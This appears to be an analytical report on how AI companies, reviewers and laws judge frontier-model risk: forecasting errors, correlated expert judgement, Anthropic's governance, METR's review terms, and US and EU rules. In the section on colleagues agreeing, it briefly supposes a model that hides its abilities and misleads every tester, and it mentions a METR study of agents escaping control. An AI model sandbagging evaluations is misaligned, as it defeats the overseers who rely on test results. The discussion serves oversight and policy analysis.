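| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
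| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

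Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. The superforecasters' skill at geopolitical questions did not carry over to AI, which is another reason to choose calibration questions close to the subject.

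Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 benchmarks were mostly close to the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench is the set of cybersecurity tasks that Campos and colleagues used in their example, and it is the benchmark in the survey most directly related to a danger that safety frameworks cover.

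Todd also chose which forecasts to include, so his comparison is not a random sample. But the direction of the errors is hard to dismiss. He attributes many of his own to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made the same compromise would have repeatedly forecast too low.

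### When ten colleagues agree

Agreement between experts is much less informative when their errors have a common cause. Suppose ten researchers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and each is wrong 20% of the time. All ten will be wrong in about one case in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if their errors all come from the same source.

Suppose there was a 30% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and all ten researchers then say it has not. If their errors are independent, the chance falls to less than one in two million. If their errors all come from one shared source, it falls only to about 10%, the same as after asking a single researcher.

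Real colleagues share some of their errors, and even partial overlap makes it much more likely that all of them are wrong together. Suppose some flaw misleads all ten in 10% of cases, and in the other cases each errs independently about 11% of the time. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, but all ten are wrong together in one case in ten, roughly a million times as often as with independent errors.

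Asking more people doesn't solve this. When *n* people give estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Colleagues at an AI company often depend on the same information, so they can miss the same problems. When Anthropic rated its biological risk "very low" in February 2026, anyone relying on the company's description of its classifiers would have missed the gap in them. Having one person check whether the classifiers were running would have been more useful than adding ten reviewers who relied on the same description.

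A model that hides its abilities would be a particularly bad source of shared error, because it could mislead everyone who tests it. Even if all the testers agreed that the model was harmless, their agreement would be weak evidence.

### What a formula leaves out

There is a good case for relying on experts anyway. A formula for AI risk couldn't be fitted to past catastrophes, because there have been none. The models also change every few months, so a formula that fitted last year's models might fail on the next ones.

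Experts can also notice a fact that a formula omits. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this week because he goes every week. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule the formula. Anthropic used its judgement in a similar way when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview even though it had no threshold for cyberattacks.

A company with a model to sell may find grounds for an exception whenever a threshold gives an unwelcome result. One solution is to let experts overrule a threshold only to hold back a model that it would allow. This would keep much of the benefit of their judgement, but a badly placed threshold would sometimes delay a harmless model, and the experts could not overrule it.

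### The standard in other industries

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies claim to know more than they do. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, though it presents only their own views. They reviewed the early 2025 versions of five frameworks and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating probabilities.

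Collman and colleagues also found that companies wrote as if they could tell for certain when a model was dangerous. For example, Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it could apply them only to models that it *believed* posed those risks. The difference matters if a test misses a dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework at the time let staff investigate and overrule a false alarm, but the company had no way to detect a dangerous ability that its tests had missed. Collman and colleagues argue that OpenAI should therefore have made very conservative decisions.

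Some older industries assume they have missed some risks. Petroleum companies distinguish documented risks from undocumented ones, and investigate accidents and near misses to find and document more. Nuclear plants have enough backup systems that they can often recover from several unprecedented failures at once. NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure, and the level of risk at which it would stop.

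Companies have since addressed part of this criticism. Anthropic now publishes an assessment of overall risk, and OpenAI's current framework requires an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. But Anthropic's August 2026 ratings are still phrases such as "very low" rather than numbers.

Older industries have better data than AI companies. A nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of pump has failed, whereas an AI company would be guessing, and Koessler and colleagues warn that such numbers can make a convenient estimate look rigorous. Collman and colleagues answer that poor understanding should lead to a wide range of estimates rather than none, and they seem right. "Between 0.1% and 10%" is not a precise estimate, but readers would learn much more from it than from "low", and they could see how much the experts disagreed. Comparing AI with older industries helps less in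 deciding whether a range is wide enough. For that, a company would need to know how often its experts' earlier ranges had contained the right answer.

### Methods that have evidence behind them

Besides Cooke's method, there are several established procedures for guiding experts to a judgement. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, see what the others said, and revise their answers over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that the feedback is anonymous, which should make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. In the IDEA protocol, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess, then say how confident they are in the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this protocol to reduce overconfidence when experts estimate how much a model with a given ability would help an attacker.

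In a large Delphi study of AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 participants estimated how severe the harm from different risks would be over five years. They mostly rated only the areas they said they knew. Participants qualified through work experience or publications, which predict accuracy poorly in other fields, so calibration questions would have been useful.

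| Method | Evidence | Known use by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting experts by their scores on calibration questions | Beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, mainly by giving narrower ranges | None |
| Combining evidence with a fixed formula | About 10% more accurate on average in health and behaviour, where outcomes are known | Some fixed test thresholds, but none fitted to catastrophic outcomes |
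| Having separate groups judge the same evidence | Measures noise, but does not show which group is right | None |
| Delphi or IDEA | Widely used in high-stakes fields, but improvement is not guaranteed | None for release decisions |
| Safety cases and other structured arguments | Make weak claims easier to find, but have no comparable record of improving accuracy | Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's proposals for training |

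No AI company is publicly known to use questions with known answers to score the people who judge its models. Anthropic surveys its staff and makes forecasts about its research, but has not published a record of its assessors' accuracy.

The easiest way to start a record of assessors' accuracy would be for them to write down a 90% range for every score before evaluators test a new model. The company would still not know who was best at predicting a catastrophe, but it could stop giving the most weight to people who were regularly wrong about the tests.

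## Who decides and who can check the decision

An AI company might publish either of these promises about its next model:

- It will not release a model that scores 80 or more on a virology test until skilled testers have spent 200 hours without finding a general way past the filters.
- It will release a model only if its leaders conclude, after weighing all the evidence, that the benefits justify the risks.

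Suppose the model scores 84, the testers get past the filters after 90 hours, and the company releases it anyway. Anyone who knows those figures can see that the company broke the first promise. But it kept the second, as long as its leaders looked at the evidence and reached a conclusion. Even if that conclusion was very bad, a critic would have to argue about the risk with people who know far more about the model.

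The first promise also has weaknesses. The company could keep it while releasing a dangerous model that scores 79, and outsiders still depend on somebody to report the figures honestly. Its advantage is that anyone with accurate figures can tell whether the company broke it. To hold a company to the second promise, an outsider has to check whether its leaders followed their own procedure, had the facts right and reasoned soundly from them. Even then, the outsider may disagree with the leaders about how much risk the benefits are worth.

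### Approval inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any development or release plans that depend on it. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it.

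The exception is when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. A second vote is sensible here because a company can nearly always point to a competitor. But the policy does not define "a major role" or specify who decides whether marginal risk plays one. The executives could avoid the vote by making much the same case with less emphasis on competitors. Anthropic could fix this by letting either the board or the trust decide for itself that marginal risk plays a major role.

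Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that a stricter system would separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, carries it out, approves decisions under it, interprets it, and receives reports from staff who think the company has broken it. Anthropic partly guards against this conflict of interest by letting staff report anonymously or to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

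At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These employees may be the best people inside the company to check the report's facts, since some of them run the systems it describes. They are less able to challenge the decision, because they work for the people who made it.

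At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board has a clearer power to reverse the decision. Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its February 2025 framework listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council among the bodies that could approve the response to an alert. It also required a corporate body to find the safety case adequate before general release. Committees can bring in more expertise, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell who was responsible for a release they think was a mistake.

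### When Anthropic must bring in outsiders

Anthropic's policy requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated research) and its public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to meaningfully assess its conclusions. The executives, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy, so the executives cannot block a review by denying that they are. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and its November determination left that question open.

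The trust could also have requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz, but did not.

When a review is mandatory, the rules are fairly demanding:

- Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and the trust must approve the choice.
- The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither may the people doing the review or their superiors, who also may not have family or romantic relationships with Anthropic staff or live with them.
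- Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation.
- They see the whole report, except for anything that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, within a week of the board receiving it.
- Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct as they like.

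Reviewers comment on whether the report has enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions are fair. This covers almost everything an outsider would want to check about a holistic assessment. The main limit is that the executives have normally approved the report before the reviewers receive it.

Anthropic also commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it followed the policy. That review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would flag a Risk Report that came out two months late or omitted the risk-benefit determination, but would pass a complete, on-time report that wrongly concluded a dangerous model was safe.

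### METR's terms

METR has done most of the external review of Anthropic's reports, under agreements that went beyond what the policy required. The terms changed a great deal during 2026.

METR began with a pilot, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that examined the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report included a redaction statement that, except where noted, the companies had not withheld anything important to METR's conclusions.

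METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September on much looser terms, according to a note on the test (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, though it also ran a few tests of its own.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
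| Test of Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and the model itself for ten business days | Review and edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of the August argument about misalignment (October 20) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of how much AI was speeding up research (November 5) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, with METR free to say so |
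| Embedded team (announced October 15) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Redact certain sensitive findings, but not veto the risk analysis |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the reviewers' conclusions changed. But because Anthropic had a veto, readers cannot treat the published reviews as a fair sample of what reviewers thought. If Anthropic had blocked a harsh review, readers might never have heard of it.

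The November terms allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers at least know when something is missing. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

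That explanation is plausible. Evidence of how a company sped up its research partly shows competitors how to do the same, whereas evidence about a misuse filter or a monitoring system gives them much less of an advantage. In the pilot, METR had needed to say much less about missing evidence. So the heavy redactions may be a problem with reviewing automated research, not with external review in general. Unfortunately, automated research is the danger for which Anthropic's policy makes review mandatory.

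METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold, but the redactions meant that readers had to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which a METR employee wrote in a personal capacity, had warned in September against relying on such verdicts. It argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other developers could then copy practices that work, scientists outside the industry could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

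Her last reason seems especially important for holistic assessments. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", readers can't tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient. Lenient evaluators then have an advantage if companies choose who evaluates them.

Timing was also a problem. METR published its review of the section on automated research twelve weeks after the August Risk Report came out and sixteen weeks after the report's coverage of Anthropic's models ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. The pace was reasonable for the amount of work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's acceleration assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and it covered only one of the several dangers in the Risk Report.

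### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It had committed to stronger outside assessment the month before, and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

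According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Embedding helps most with the facts. A reviewer with access to internal systems might have found the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers months earlier.

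The critic SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges was replying to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company could not normally audit it.

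Anthropic's conflict rules only partly address this. They exclude reviewers who live with Anthropic staff or are currently in relationships with them, but not friends or former partners of staff. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the models and works on Anthropic's equipment. Still, METR's record is evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Its review of the February report agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. METR (2026) also advises readers to use the original review rather than the later version, which METR updated when it expected Anthropic to make corrections.

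The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic can still release the model or end the arrangement. Publicity gives METR some influence, especially now that Anthropic has public shareholders, but much less than the power to block a release would.

### Whether there was anybody to ask

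In March, Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic's new policy still relied largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic replies that it is treating external review as an experiment because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice", wording that remains in version 3.4.

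The reply's point about capacity was fair. A few specialist organisations can test models for dangerous capabilities, but METR spent eleven weeks on one question, which suggests how much work a full review of every Risk Report would take. Several developers would also need reviews at the same time. Reviewers need to learn what good evidence looks like, and a developer could meet a formal duty to hire a reviewer by hiring an incompetent one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

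But it does not explain why the duty had to be so narrow. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to working with reviewers as they became available, which would have encouraged people to set up review organisations. Anthropic has since shown that much more was possible, because by December it was working with three evaluators and talking to others. Yet its policy still required review only under the two narrow conditions. If Anthropic made its current practice a requirement, dropping it would at least be a visible change to the policy.

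### What the law adds

Four sets of rules now affect these decisions, three of them from American states. Each gives outsiders some way to check a company, but not all of them let outsiders check the judgement itself.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate before a release, and how it uses third parties. It must also cover models that only staff use. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million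 per violation.

California law therefore makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. A developer could adopt the second promise from the start of this section, describe the process its leaders use to weigh the evidence, and comply by following that process. The law may encourage vagueness, because a precise threshold is easier to break and so carries more legal risk. But a company that materially changes its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

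SB 53's strongest check on a company's judgement is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A regulator could compare a company's public risk rating with what its staff wrote internally. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can be punished for misrepresenting its judgement but not for judging badly.

A company might break its best-known safety promises without breaking the framework it has filed to satisfy the law, because the two can be in separate documents. Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal definitions, such as California's, in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI also has a separate governance framework.

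New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and resembles California's law. The Paypers reported in November 2026, in "New York RAISE Act", that developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by barring a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That clause would have let a court decide whether a company's judgement was reasonable, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it.

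Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit would be a clear improvement on a company's own account of whether it kept its promises. How far it tests the company's judgement depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can find that it skipped a required test. But if the framework only requires leaders to weigh the evidence, the auditor will have little to compare their conclusion with.

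The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they have. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company proceeds like this:

1. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can add other measures, such as estimates of the risk, or use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
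2. It explains why staying within those tiers or criteria would keep the risk acceptable.
3. It leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail.
4. It continues developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the determination, describes the conditions under which the justification would stop holding, and explains how the company decided and whether outsiders contributed.

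This combines the two promises by requiring measurable tiers and making the company defend its judgement that they are in the right place. Developers generally also have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators that Anthropic pointed out.

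The AI Office can question a company's justification and run its own tests on the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers and, if necessary, make them restrict or withdraw a model. Unlike the American laws, EU law therefore lets an outside body reject a company's judgement. A company still chooses its own tiers, and regulators may hesitate to overrule people who know the model better. The public sees less than the AI Office because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

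| Rules | What an outside body can test |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether the company published a framework, followed it and described its risks honestly |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, with faster reports of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Compliance, checked every year by an independent auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The judgement itself, including the reasons for accepting the remaining risk |

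### Waiting periods set by law

In late 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that companies should not make all these decisions alone. Their proposals would partly restore the role of fixed rules.

On November 30, Amodei proposed federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's voluntary two-week wait before using a new model to develop later ones is a first step towards the speed limit. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

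The length of the wait could make a large difference. If a company trains a new frontier model every 100 days, its researchers would have the newest model 86% of the time with a 14-day wait, 40% with a 60-day wait, and 10% with a 90-day wait. Under the two longer waits, most of the work on each model would rely on the previous generation. This would slow the loop in which better models help build better models, without stopping training or keeping the new model from customers.

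A waiting period is also much easier to check than a conclusion about risk, because an embedded evaluator could see from the logs when staff first used the model. Somebody would still have to decide whether a model advances the frontier and which research counts, but these are narrower questions than whether the model is safe. The wait would end on a set date whatever the company found, so for it to be useful, someone would need the power to extend it if the evaluators found a problem.

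Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, so his proposal is meant to slow companies while they test. He wants any federal law to "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence when their models cause harm.

That last point would give courts a role in checking holistic judgements. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". A court applying that standard would ask whether the decision was reasonable, which is outside the scope of a check on procedure. Both men think liability alone is not enough. Courts usually act after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes described in its own framework.

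### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI had already asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, appeared on the same day as Amodei's second essay and calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

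The limits would rise in steps as people became better at AI safety and more confident in it. At each step, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. If competitors adopted the same limits, a developer that stopped at one would not be overtaken by another that carried on. Anthropic gave this problem of being overtaken as its reason for dropping its own promise to pause.

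To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported a week earlier that the company's chief scientist favoured limits based partly on this measure, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is

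*(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve and takes little compute to measure, so it avoids some of the problems with saturated tests. But developers would have to agree on how to calculate it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 13.5 and looks much worse. Calculating perplexity per letter or byte instead of per token would solve this. The passage also has to be new to both models, since a model that has memorised it will get an artificially low score.

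A harder problem is that perplexity does not directly measure dangerous capabilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, including cyberattacks, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most worrying progress, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests too.

The proposal would clarify when a developer has to defend its safeguards, but it doesn't specify the level of the first limit or how to pass the check. Someone would still have to judge whether people could monitor the model well enough. If each developer made that judgement for itself, the shared limit would work much like OpenAI's present Critical level, except that it would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.
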